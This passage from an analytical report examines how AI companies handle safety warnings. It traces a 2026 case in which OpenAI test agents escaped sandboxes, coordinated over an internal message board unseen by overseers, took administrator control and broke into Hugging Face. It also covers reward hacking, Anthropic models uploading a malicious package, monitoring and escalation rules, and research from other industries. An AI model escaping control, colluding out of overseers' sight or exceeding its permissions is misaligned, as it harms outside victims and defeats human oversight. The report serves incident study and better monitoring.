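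An investigator with full access could do most of the checks in a few weeks. The question about profits is harder, because executives can always find a respectable reason for a decision. A long list of decisions would help, because it could show whether executives regularly accepted cheap safety recommendations and rejected expensive ones. If they did, the reasons they gave each time would matter less.

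A company still has to respond to the last complaint, that the whole project is reckless. If many of its own researchers believe this, its board should know, and the directors can debate whether to continue. But treating the complaint as a safety-culture problem would be a mistake, because it could lead managers to believe that better reporting channels would satisfy people who want them to stop. Those people would reasonably feel that nobody had listened.

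The opposite mistake is probably more common. A manager who knows that an employee opposes the race may treat everything she says as campaigning against it. Many people who work on safety also favour slowing AI development, or "pacing", a term that Wang coined and the July letter popularised. A company that discounted their reports would lose information from the people most likely to notice a problem. An engineer who thinks that nobody should build these models can still be right that a biology test allowed one attempt where the framework required ten, and the company could confirm this from the test logs.

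## What incident reports show about missed warnings

A company investigating an incident can use timestamped alerts and logs, whereas an employee describing an ignored warning usually relies on memory. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a long technical report on how its models had broken into Hugging Face the month before. Most of it covers what the models did, but it includes enough dates to trace several warnings through the company to where each one stopped.

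OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, to measure how dangerous they could be. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to prevent free access to the internet. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, did most of the damage.

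Many copies of these models worked at once as agents, each on its own task. Without being told to, they found a way to use a shared internal service as a message board, then reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), done with the safety group Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack.

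### From late May to 21 July

The table draws on OpenAI's technical report and the summary it published the same day.

| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | Who knew | Who could stop the work, and what they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using the message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | An unnamed internal team | Unclear; the activity continued through June |
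| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test were using the board and moving through the research network | On-call responders | The responders could recommend a halt, and advised that none was needed |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the shared service | Incident responders and the leaders in charge of them | OpenAI took the service offline and repaired it; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
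| 8–13 July | Nothing about the new break-out | Nobody | Nobody knew there was anything to stop |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | Staff who followed the news | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Someone or something was misusing internal credentials | Security responders | They began stopping the tests that afternoon |
| 20 July | OpenAI's own agents were probably the intruders | Responders and executives | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |
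| 21 July | The link to Hugging Face | The public | OpenAI disclosed its role |

The late-May sighting was probably the best chance to prevent the attack, because OpenAI was still training new research models. Its investigators later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around the limits of their environment. This cheating became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. Someone who investigated in May might have corrected the behavior as it developed. OpenAI concedes only that the rewards "may have contributed" to what the model did in July.

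OpenAI has not explained whether the team that saw the behaviour told anyone else, or whether it could have paused a training run. The team may have missed the significance of what it saw, told a manager who missed it, or sent a clear warning to a department that had no authority over training. Each failure would need a different remedy.

The responders on 27 June traced the alert to a hacking test and recognised that its agents were using the shared service as a message board. They apparently did not know that agents had gained administrator control of that service the evening before. OpenAI hasn't published the responders' reasons for letting the test continue, but people expect hacking during a hacking test, so an alert from one is easy to dismiss.

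By 5 July the agents had been so active that the shared service stopped working, a problem any engineering team recognises. The investigation that followed uncovered the takeover, and OpenAI fixed the flaw and reported it to the software's maker. But OpenAI concedes that the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. On-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but their finding either never reached those leaders or reached them in a form that did not seem important.

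The leaders therefore dealt with how the agents had got in. If they had known the board's history, they might also have asked why agents with separate tasks were working together, a problem that a software repair could not fix. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, about a day after the tests resumed. NASA's engineers had likewise fixed each fault in the boosters and flown again.

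Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack itself, although the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. The agents also wrote out their reasoning, and one carried on after noting that its actions were "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI had this in its records, but no person or automated monitor was checking them.

Hugging Face found the break-in without OpenAI's help. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until a week after the break-in, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

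OpenAI was also slow to stop the tests once an alert came. Its security tool raised the alarm at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. By then, the agents had read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alarm. Managers with the authority to stop a model also need to know where all its copies are running. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything using that family of models, but then found another version still running, which it shut down on 29 July.

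### How much earlier monitoring would have helped

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating or sabotage. They covered many of its main training runs and most use of coding agents by its staff, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have caught the activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

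The estimate is for the system OpenAI was running in late August, not the one it had in early July. After learning what had happened, the company had also tuned the monitors used in its investigation to recognise this kind of behaviour, and a monitor will naturally do well at finding an incident its designers have just spent a month studying. OpenAI does not say how much of that tuning went into the system behind the estimate.

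Even if the estimate is right, a day's warning is short compared with what OpenAI already had. The late-May sighting came about six weeks before the breach, and the June alert came two weeks before. An extra page on 10 July would also have gone to people who had to decide whether a strange event in a hacking test justified stopping it, and the decision on 27 June had been not to stop. In terms of the earlier formula, monitoring would have raised the chance of detection but not necessarily the chance that anyone acted.

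Still, automated monitoring might have helped more than the estimate suggests. A monitor can show responders an agent's stated intention to attack an outside company, which is much harder to explain away than unusual network traffic. The responders in June might have given different advice if they could have read the agents' reasoning alongside the alert.

### Monitoring, communication and commercial pressure

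People have blamed the incident on gaps in monitoring, staff failing to pass on information, and a rush to release models. None of these explanations fits the whole sequence of events, so the dates help to distinguish between them.

The gap in monitoring explains why OpenAI missed the attack while it was happening, but not how it handled the warning signs that a team, a security tool and a group of responders had all detected in the weeks before. OpenAI partly accepts this, writing that weaknesses in how it "responded to and escalated early warning signs" also contributed to the incident.

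Poor communication fits the late-May sighting and the events of 5 July, when some employees had information that the people in charge needed. It fits 27 June less well, because the responders had the main facts that day and misjudged them. Choo describes this kind of failure, in which people do not recognise a warning. Better reporting lines do little to prevent it, and on 27 June a faster channel would only have delivered the same advice sooner. OpenAI accurately calls reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a route its trainers did not intend, "a common problem in training and evaluations", but staff who see cheating every week may have trouble noticing when it becomes something worse.

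The evidence for commercial pressure comes mainly from the two employees' emails about monitoring and the executives' reply about the release schedule. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times story, adds that outside researchers found several security flaws at OpenAI, which the company at first dismissed. The emails were about the same kind of monitoring gap that later left OpenAI unable to see what was happening, so commercial pressure may have been a cause of that gap rather than a competing explanation for the incident.

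*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same story, includes OpenAI's reply. A spokesperson said that the company takes every safety report seriously and has channels for raising them, but that it needed to improve faster. The summary also includes employees' claims that the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make most everyday security decisions, with little involvement from Sam Altman. If so, an investigator should find out what those two knew on 27 June and 7 July.

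Some evidence counts against the commercial explanation. The model that did most of the damage had no launch date, and no published document shows that a release schedule influenced the responders in June or the decision to restart testing in July. The company restarted testing two days after a serious compromise, which could mean that it was in a hurry or that it believed it had fixed the problem.

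The strongest public evidence is for poor communication and poor judgement before 8 July, and for missing monitors after that. Commercial pressure is a credible reason why the monitors were missing, but the evidence so far is one email exchange and the impressions of people who knew the company. The messages in which someone approved the restart on 7 July would help a great deal, because they would show whether anyone mentioned a deadline or asked what the agents had been doing.

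### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and testing where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For escalation, it is writing a severity scale for model misbehaviour, with a set response at each level. It also plans to specify which teams must take part and who can pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. OpenAI still had to settle these points in late August, which suggests that they were unclear in July.

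OpenAI's new rule limits the investigation of severe alerts to 30 minutes before a pause, and the company also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If both limits had applied to the 12:03 alert on 19 July, the tests should have paused by about 13:03, well before the agents read the secrets at 14:43. This rough comparison is generous to the rule, because the rule covers alerts from the monitors that read models' reasoning, whereas a conventional security tool raised the alarm that day.

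The rule would also have changed what the responders had to decide on 27 June. They could explain the activity, but it was real, so they could not have dismissed the alert as a false positive. But the rule would have helped only if the system had classed the alert as severe, and it might not have done so for unusual network traffic from a hacking test.

OpenAI's deadline does least for the late-May sighting, which came from a team of employees, because the deadline starts when a monitor pages someone. For staff reports of misbehaving models, OpenAI promises that they will be "triaged and escalated appropriately". It could start the same deadline when an employee makes a report. That would produce more false alarms, though probably not many, since engineers are usually reluctant to wake their colleagues at night.

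False alarms are a problem for the automated system too. If nearly every page is a false alarm, responders will learn to find reasons to dismiss pages within half an hour. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases. These changes would remove the delay, but the company would still rely on whoever sets the threshold.

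### Anthropic's tests and the Medicare portal

Axios reported that two other companies, Anthropic and Meta, said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. It wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

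That judgement is about the models, but Anthropic also has to explain why nobody noticed the connection before the tests began. OpenAI's agents had to break through controls, whereas Anthropic's staff had left a way out open by mistake. On these facts, the problem was less that staff missed a warning than that they didn't routinely check the network before each test, which could have prevented the harm.

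Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, and 杨 writes that the companies did not know about the attacks while they were happening. OpenAI's accident may have prompted its rivals to search their own logs. If so, evidence of real break-ins went unnoticed in company records until the accident gave them a reason to look.

In July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and told the public the next day. It was much slower to notify the Australian government after one of its agents breached a Medicare data portal in June. The government did not hear of the breach until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

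Those two dates don't show how much of the delay in the Medicare case came from OpenAI's failure to find the breach and how much from its failure to report it. Discovering a breach in July and waiting until September to report it would be worse than discovering it in September and reporting it the same week, because waiting to tell the victim also delays the victim's own repairs. OpenAI's August plan listed notifying affected parties among the decisions that needed a clear owner, so the company may have had no settled procedure for it.

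The law may not always require a company to report such incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents only once a model is on the market. The model that drove the Hugging Face attack was never on the market. Companies test their most dangerous models before release, so incidents are quite likely during the period the requirement doesn't cover.

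### Judging a warning after the disaster

People who know the outcome of an event tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Readers of OpenAI's timeline see three warnings in a row leading to the Hugging Face incident, but the people who received those warnings saw each one among many other alerts, bugs and odd results, most of which turned out not to matter.

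A fair reader should therefore ask what a careful person would have done with only the information available that day. The answer differs for each of the three dates. In late May, the agents had reached the internet even though the rules forbade it. People could know that a barrier had failed without foreseeing an attack on another company, so it is a weak excuse to say that the need to fix it was clear only in hindsight.

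The responders' advice on 27 June was wrong, but sensible people could have given it. The responders had seen aggressive behaviour in a test designed to provoke it, and they may have thought the activity would stay on OpenAI's network. On 5 July the leaders knew that a shared service had been completely taken over. Rebuilding it was reasonable, but restarting the same tests two days later without finding out how the agents had been cooperating is harder to defend, even without hindsight.

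In its concession about early signals, OpenAI wrote "could have" in the technical report and "should have" in the summary published the same day. OpenAI admitted fault only in the summary, since "could have" is compatible with everyone having behaved reasonably. It qualified both statements with the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight", which is fair for the June alert but somewhat too lenient for the late-May sighting.

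### Reports that companies write about themselves

OpenAI chose which dates to include and how to describe them. Its outside lawyers were central to the response, and the security firm CrowdStrike was assisting them. By the time the report came out, Alabama's attorney general had sent a subpoena and 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve its documents. Investigators may check the company's claims, so it has reason both to be accurate and to admit little.

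The report covers the models in much more detail than the people. It gives the times of particular agent actions to the minute, but the late-May sighting gets one sentence, with no exact date or names. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing its processes for responding to such incidents. Most of the published investigation therefore looks outward, at the models, and the review of OpenAI's own practices was unfinished. This may be partly because analysing logs is easier than interviewing people about their decisions.

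METR's review did not fill this gap, because its terms excluded OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. It focused on 7 to 13 July, after all three early warnings. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, though METR reported no important redactions beyond those it marked. The reviewers also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledged that this worry affected some of their drafting and editing choices, but they stood by their conclusions.

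OpenAI could not easily have misstated the dates of the attack in its account, because Hugging Face separately investigated the break-in. The late-May sighting is credible because admitting it goes against OpenAI's interests. The claims that most need checking are those that help the company and depend on records only it holds, such as the estimate that its new monitoring would have worked.

Omissions are harder to detect. Forlini noticed that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents, which could show whether staff had told the agents to stay within bounds. OpenAI's August accounts also omit the two employees' emails, which reporters revealed a month later. A technical report might reasonably leave out a general complaint about monitoring, but readers in August could have concluded that the first warning came from a strange event in late May, although people inside the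 company had already been worried about its monitoring for some time.

### The warnings that nobody counts

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). A company that monitors carefully and publishes what it finds will have a longer list than one that does neither. Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* quotes a professor who warned that companies might hide problems if reporting them automatically led to punishment. It also points out that a company cannot disclose behaviour it never detected.

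Incident reports also leave out the warnings that a company handled well. Suppose one company misses one of the 20 serious warnings it receives in a year, and another misses one of two. If each publishes a report about its missed warning, the two look equally careless, although the first missed 5% and the second missed half. OpenAI's reports show that its people mishandled several warnings in the summer of 2026, but they cannot show how often it mishandles warnings in general, or whether Anthropic does better.

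METR has asked companies to log cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder. This would help, but an incident log would miss a test that someone stopped before anything went wrong. To include such tests, the log would have to start with the warning. For each severe alert or staff report, a company could record when it arrived, who saw it, whether and how quickly they paused the work, and what caused the warning.

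OpenAI's 30-minute rule should create much of this record automatically, because each alert sent to a responder has a time and an outcome. The company could publish the totals every quarter without revealing how its models or defences work. If the totals showed that responders paused the work after 40 of 50 severe alerts, and that three of the ten they dismissed later proved to be real, outsiders would learn more about how the company handles warnings than from another long account of one disaster.

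## What surveys and case studies from other industries show

Incident reports describe an organisation after something has gone wrong. Researchers in older industries have tried to find trouble sooner by asking employees how seriously their organisation takes safety, known as its safety climate, and comparing the answers with accident records. If the answers predict accidents, AI companies have a good reason to measure their own safety climate.

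### How well safety climate predicts accidents

Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, combined the results of 90 studies and separated two kinds of measurement. In the first, researchers pair each worker's opinion of safety at work with that worker's accidents. In the second, they average the opinions of a team or whole organisation whose members broadly agree, and pair the average with the group's accident record.

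A correlation measures how closely two things move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no such relationship. Here, a negative correlation means a better climate goes with fewer accidents. The correlation was −0.14 for individuals (27,639 people) and −0.39 for groups (421 groups in 13 samples).

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two measures have in common. Differences in climate could therefore account for about 15% of the differences in accidents between groups, but only 2% of those between individuals. To put this more concretely, suppose a company ranks 200 teams by safety climate and looks at the worse 100. If climate had nothing to do with accidents, about 50 of them would have more accidents than the typical team. At a correlation of −0.39, about 63 would. (This assumes that both measures follow a bell curve, which accident counts rarely do, so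 it is only a rough guide.)

A company could choose which teams to inspect first better by using the survey than by picking at random. But a poor score isn't enough to conclude that a particular team is unsafe, since 37 of the 100 teams with worse scores would have fewer accidents than the typical team.

The evidence is mostly against the idea that criticism of an employer's safety correlates with accidents only because workers who dislike their employer both criticise its safety and remember more accidents. Across groups of workers, Christian and colleagues found a stronger correlation when the accidents came from medical or official records (−0.42) than when workers reported their own (−0.21), though only two samples used workers' own reports.

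### How accidents change the answers

Only 12 of the 90 studies followed workplaces over time, so the link might exist because a poor climate causes accidents, or because accidents make people think worse of the climate. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) noticed in *Safety Climate and Injuries* that many studies claiming to show the effect of climate on injuries had counted injuries from before the survey. They analysed these studies separately from those that counted later injuries. The last column of the table shows the same 200-team calculation for each result, in which chance alone would produce 50 of the worse 100.

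| What the researchers compared | Source | Sample | Correlation | Variation in common | Worse 100 with above-typical accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group climate and accidents, mostly at one point in time | Christian and colleagues | 421 groups | −0.39 | 15% | 63 |
| Group climate and later injuries | Beus and colleagues | 448 groups | −0.24 | 6% | 58 |
| Injuries and later group climate | Beus and colleagues | 251 groups | −0.29 | 8% | 59 |

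Injuries predicted later survey answers (−0.29) at least as well as survey answers predicted later injuries (−0.24). The difference is too small to mean much, because the margins of error overlap widely. But it makes sense that injuries predict later answers, since people who have just seen a colleague hurt will reconsider how much their managers care.

A survey taken after an accident partly measures how staff reacted to it. If OpenAI had surveyed its staff in August 2026, low scores would have been partly a reaction to the Hugging Face incident, so they could not have proved that the culture caused it. It is more dangerous when a company takes risks and avoids accidents by luck for a year, because its scores will probably rise and add to the false assurance that theorists of drift describe.

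Beus and colleagues found that safety climate surveys predicted injuries less well when researchers counted injuries over longer periods, perhaps because workplaces change after the survey. The link ranged from strong in some workplaces to absent in others. Employees' view of management's commitment to safety was the only aspect of climate that consistently predicted later injuries (−0.30).

Some surveys also ask how dangerous the job is, which strengthens the correlation between answers and injuries because dangerous jobs tend to injure more people. But a roofer can work for a careful firm and still say, correctly, that roofing is dangerous. An AI company would confuse the same two things if it asked staff whether they worried about advanced AI and counted the worried answers as criticism of its own practices.

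Underreporting probably makes the published correlation between climate and injuries weaker than the true one. Beus and colleagues cite a government audit suggesting that American workers fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries, partly for fear of discipline. If that fear is greatest at workplaces with the worst climates, their records make them look safer than they are.

### Nuclear plants and their regulators

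*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) examined how safely whole nuclear plants ran. That is closer to what an AI company would want to know than workplace injuries, which are a poor proxy for a reactor accident or an escaped AI model. The paper analysed 2,876 survey responses, collected in the summer of 2010, from 63 sites, or 97% of the operating nuclear power plants in the United States. It compared each site's average score with eleven measures kept by the regulator and an industry body for 2010 and 2011.

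Plants with better scores had fewer unplanned emergency shutdowns in 2010 (correlation of −0.37) and 2011 (−0.27). In 2011 they also had cleaner cooling systems and less extra oversight from the regulator. Of the 22 correlations with the overall score, 13 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. The measures overlap, so the 13 results are not independent, but chance is still a poor explanation for the pattern.

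The rate of workplace injuries, the figure that companies most like to publish, was the only one of the eleven measures with no significant link to the overall score in either year. In 2010 the correlation was almost exactly zero.

Morrow and colleagues caution that one survey cannot show what causes what. Good managers could make staff happier and the plant run more smoothly, or an old, troublesome reactor could hurt both morale and performance. Inspectors may also look harder at a plant with a bad reputation and so find more problems. But closer inspection can't explain the emergency shutdowns, because a reactor shuts down whether or not an inspector is watching.

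The choice of questions mattered here too. Nearly everyone agreed that raising safety concerns was their own responsibility, with an average of 6.54 out of 7, so the answers were almost no use for telling plants apart. Questions about whether people at the site promptly reported problems, and about how the site made decisions, were much more informative. An AI company that asks its engineers whether they care about safety will learn very little, because nearly all of them will say they do.

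### Why good teams report more errors

In the 1990s, Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson expected better-led hospital teams to make fewer drug errors. As Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* recounts, she studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. Investigators spent six months looking for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Staff also completed a separate survey about their unit and its nurse manager.

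Units that rated their manager's coaching highly had more detected errors, not fewer, as she had expected. The correlation was 0.74. Rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 detected errors per thousand patient-days among units doing similar work.

Edmondson's explanation was that the better-led units were more willing to report mistakes, not that they made more of them. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, observed all eight units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that a nurse in a punitive unit who had made an error said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

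Leadership seems to have affected what people reported more than what they did. The best evidence is that good coaching correlated strongly with errors known only because someone volunteered them (0.79), but much more weakly with errors that investigators also found in patients' charts (0.31, which could have been chance).

Another possibility is that the best managers ran the units with the sickest patients, who need more drugs and so give staff more chances to make a mistake. But those units should also have had more bad drug reactions that involved no mistake, and Psych Safety notes that these showed no relationship to leadership. The study's main weakness is that it covered only eight units, so one or two unusual ones could change the result. Only 55% of staff returned the survey. Edmondson also accepted that she could not separate the number of errors people made from the number they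 found.

A company that receives few complaints should be cautious about treating this as good news, because managers who frighten their staff into silence can look like the safest in the company.

A company can check whether few reports mean few problems by counting the problems a second way. For example, staff at an AI company might report 30 breaches of its testing rules in a year. An auditor then checks a random sample of tests and finds 20 breaches, five of which staff had already reported. This suggests that staff report about a quarter of breaches, so the total is roughly 120. If staff report 60 breaches the next year, and the auditor finds that they had reported ten out of 20, the total is still about 120. The company is then no less safe than before, and it knows about twice as many of its problems.

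Biologists use this method to count fish in a lake. It works only if auditors don't tend to find the same breaches that staff report. If both groups have come to see a practice as normal, they will miss it, and the true total will be higher than the estimate.

### Internal reports and later lawsuits

Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) analyzed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American firms. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, a 2018 draft of the paper found that firms faced fewer lawsuits when more employees used the reporting system, gave more detail, and saw management follow up. In that draft, a firm one standard deviation above the average in its use of the system (roughly, ahead of five firms in six) had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over three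 years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

These effects are modest and have other possible explanations. A well-run, profitable firm may encourage reports and also give people fewer reasons to sue. Welch writes in NAVEX's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting* that firms with more reports were also more profitable, which fits this explanation as well as the idea that reports prevent lawsuits. NAVEX sells reporting systems and supplied the data, so it has an interest in the result, though this doesn't make the result wrong. All the firms had also chosen to buy a reporting system, so the study provides no evidence about firms that hadn't.

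AI companies can compare the number of reports their employees file with the usual number elsewhere. NAVEX's *2025 Whistleblowing and Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2025) covers organisations with nearly 70 million employees, who filed 2.15 million reports in 2024, or about three for every 100 employees. At that rate, a company of 2,000 people would expect about 60 a year. These reports cover every kind of misconduct, so an AI company should expect far fewer about its safety framework. The average is also too high, because NAVEX left out customers with fewer than ten reports. Some of those customers were small, but the rule also excludes any large organisation whose employees had almost stopped reporting.

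Welch found that firms with more internal reports had fewer complaints to regulators. At the nuclear plants, Morrow and colleagues found that sites where staff saw less of a questioning attitude had more complaints to the regulator, in the same year (−0.41) and the next (−0.48). People seem to go outside when they have lost confidence in the internal route. The two OpenAI employees who spoke to reporters, for example, had first emailed executives about monitoring. An AI company should therefore see a rise in internal reports and a fall in outside complaints as a good sign, and be alarmed by the reverse.

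### Who exposes corporate fraud

Some wrongdoing comes out only because someone goes outside the company. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined every reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and asked who had brought it to light. In a 2007 draft, which covered companies with more than $750 million in assets, Dyck and colleagues gave these shares:

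| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 19% |
| Industry regulators | 16% |
| Auditors | 14% |
| Media | 14% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main financial regulator | 6% |

Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed more corporate frauds than any other group, but still fewer than one in five. People whose official job was to find fraud made only 35% of discoveries before 2002, when Congress tightened the rules on company accounts, and slightly more than half afterwards. Giving someone a clear duty to look therefore seems to help.

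Employees often know the most about fraud at their company but have little reason to report it. Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) quotes a study's finding that employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing". The exception was fraud against the government, because American law lets a person who brings evidence of it keep part of the money recovered. The study's 2007 draft found that these payments encouraged detection without leading to more frivolous lawsuits.

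The study covers only frauds that somebody discovered. An auditor who catches a problem early may prevent a public scandal, and that success would never appear in the data. Employees might also know about many frauds they never mention.

Rewards could help expose an AI executive who knowingly hides a dangerous result, but they would do much less about drift, in which a team sincerely believes its result is fine.

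Still, no single group revealed more than a fifth of the frauds, which is a good argument for protecting a wider range of people than California's SB 53 does.

### Texas City and the wrong number

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. Some of the liquid escaped, and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. For 2004, the refinery had reported one of the lowest injury rates in its history, even though three workers died there that year.

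An injury rate mostly reflects falls, cuts and strains. Engineers use "process safety" to mean keeping dangerous materials under control by maintaining the valves, alarms and vents that contain them. A refinery can reduce falls with handrails and training while its alarms stop working. In 2007 an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that its process safety was acceptable. The nuclear results fit this well, since injuries were the only measure with no significant link to the overall culture score.

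BP also had a survey that revealed the danger its injury rate had missed. In late 2004 the refinery's manager brought in consultants, who surveyed more than 1,000 employees and interviewed over 100. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the explosion, the consultants reported about two months beforehand, in January 2005, that many workers feared a catastrophe. BP did not act on the findings in time.

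Texas City is only one refinery, and employees at other sites may have been just as afraid without any explosion. But the case shows that a company can sincerely track safety and still measure the wrong kind. AI companies have measures similar to the injury rate, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses or the number of jailbreaks that users find. These figures are easy to count and worth improving, but they would not have shown that a research model could leave its test environment, because that depended on sandboxes, permissions and people who answer alerts.

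### Boeing's documents and Boeing's employees

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. The reviewers read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, interviewed over 250 people and published their report in February 2024. They started work in 2023, so much of their evidence predates the accident of 5 January 2024, when a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX 9 in flight.

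The experts found that Boeing's written safety procedures broadly followed international standards, but they found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff. Many employees did not understand their part in the safety system, and some were unsure which of several reporting channels to use or doubted that their reports would stay confidential. Boeing had reorganised the engineers who approve designs on the regulator's behalf, to protect them from pressure, but the experts thought managers could still retaliate against them, for instance through decisions about pay.

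Someone who had read only Boeing's documents would have given the company a fairly good mark. Published grades of AI companies' safety frameworks could mislead in the same way, because they also rely on documents. The panel learned more by asking people what they would do with a concern and comparing their answers with the written procedure. An AI company could easily do the same by asking 50 randomly chosen engineers where they would report a skipped test and counting how many knew.

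The panel did not compare Boeing with Airbus or any other manufacturer, so nobody can tell from its report whether Boeing's staff were unusually confused. After two crashes and years of investigations, they may also have been more critical than employees elsewhere, but that would not explain why they didn't know which channel to use.

Texas City and Boeing are both famous failures, and collections of cases have the same problem. In 2023 Sedlar and colleagues reviewed 33 studies that applied normalisation of deviance to high-risk industries. Recurring themes included pressure to produce, the organisation's culture and a lack of bad consequences when people broke the rules. Barkett and colleagues note that the review found such dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. They take this as a sign that the dynamics arise in any organisation that manages risk under competitive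 pressure.

The concept's spread across industries makes it hard to dismiss as peculiar to NASA. But the review selected papers that already used the concept, so its presence in every industry is not surprising. Like the individual cases, the review cannot show how common drift is.

### What transfers to AI companies

Surveys work best where there are many similar groups and plenty of accidents to count, and the AI industry has few of either. A researcher needs about 134 groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.24. With only the nine AI companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.67 to be statistically significant, far stronger than any in the accident studies. So we shouldn't expect a ranking of AI companies by safety culture to predict which of them will have the next disaster.

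Comparing teams within a company is more promising. A large developer may have 50 or more teams, and in the older research group averages were much better predictors than individual opinions. Predicting something more common than a disaster would also help. Christian and colleagues found that group climate had a correlation of 0.51 with how safely people behaved, compared with −0.39 for accidents. About 28 teams would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.51. An AI company could compare each team's score with how often the team later postponed a required test or dismissed an alert that turned out to be real.

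Reporting averages by team makes it harder to keep answers anonymous, though. In a safety team of six, a manager can often guess who gave the most negative answers, especially if one member has recently argued with her. An outside firm could hold the answers and report only on teams above a certain size, but that would hide the results for small specialist teams, which may matter most.

AI companies also change much faster than nuclear plants. A team may double in size, get a new manager and start work on a different model within a few months. If predictions weaken with time even in factories, a yearly survey at an AI company will often describe teams that have since changed. A short survey every quarter would be better, with an extra one after a reorganisation. Companies should also record the dates of incidents alongside the results, so that nobody mistakes the effect of an accident for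 its cause.

High survey scores are less reassuring in AI because the industry is young. Barkett and colleagues call the leading AI companies "adolescent institutions", with no mature standards to measure against. An engineer who has never seen a well-run test programme may sincerely give a bad one six out of seven. Nuclear workers can judge their plant against decades of rules and known accidents, but Morrow and colleagues note that even in that industry no agreed score separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one.

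Factual questions would help with this. The answer to "Has your team skipped a required test in the past three months?" depends much less on a person's standards than the answer to "Does your team take safety seriously?" Someone can also check the first answer against the logs. If a team reports no skipped tests and the logs show four, its members were either afraid to report them or did not know the tests were required, and the company should find out which.

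The evidence is good enough to justify a cheap survey that shows a company where to look. A sensible company would decide in advance that a bad result triggers an inspection, with a named person in charge and a deadline of a few weeks. BP's managers had about two months between the consultants' report and the explosion, enough time to inspect the units their workers feared most.

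## What controlled experiments show

One refinery can't show how much inspections usually help, even if an inspection in early 2005 might have prevented the explosion at Texas City. Comparing companies that often examine themselves with companies that rarely do is only slightly more informative, because those that do it more may also have richer owners, more cautious managers or more dangerous work, and any of these could explain a difference in accidents.

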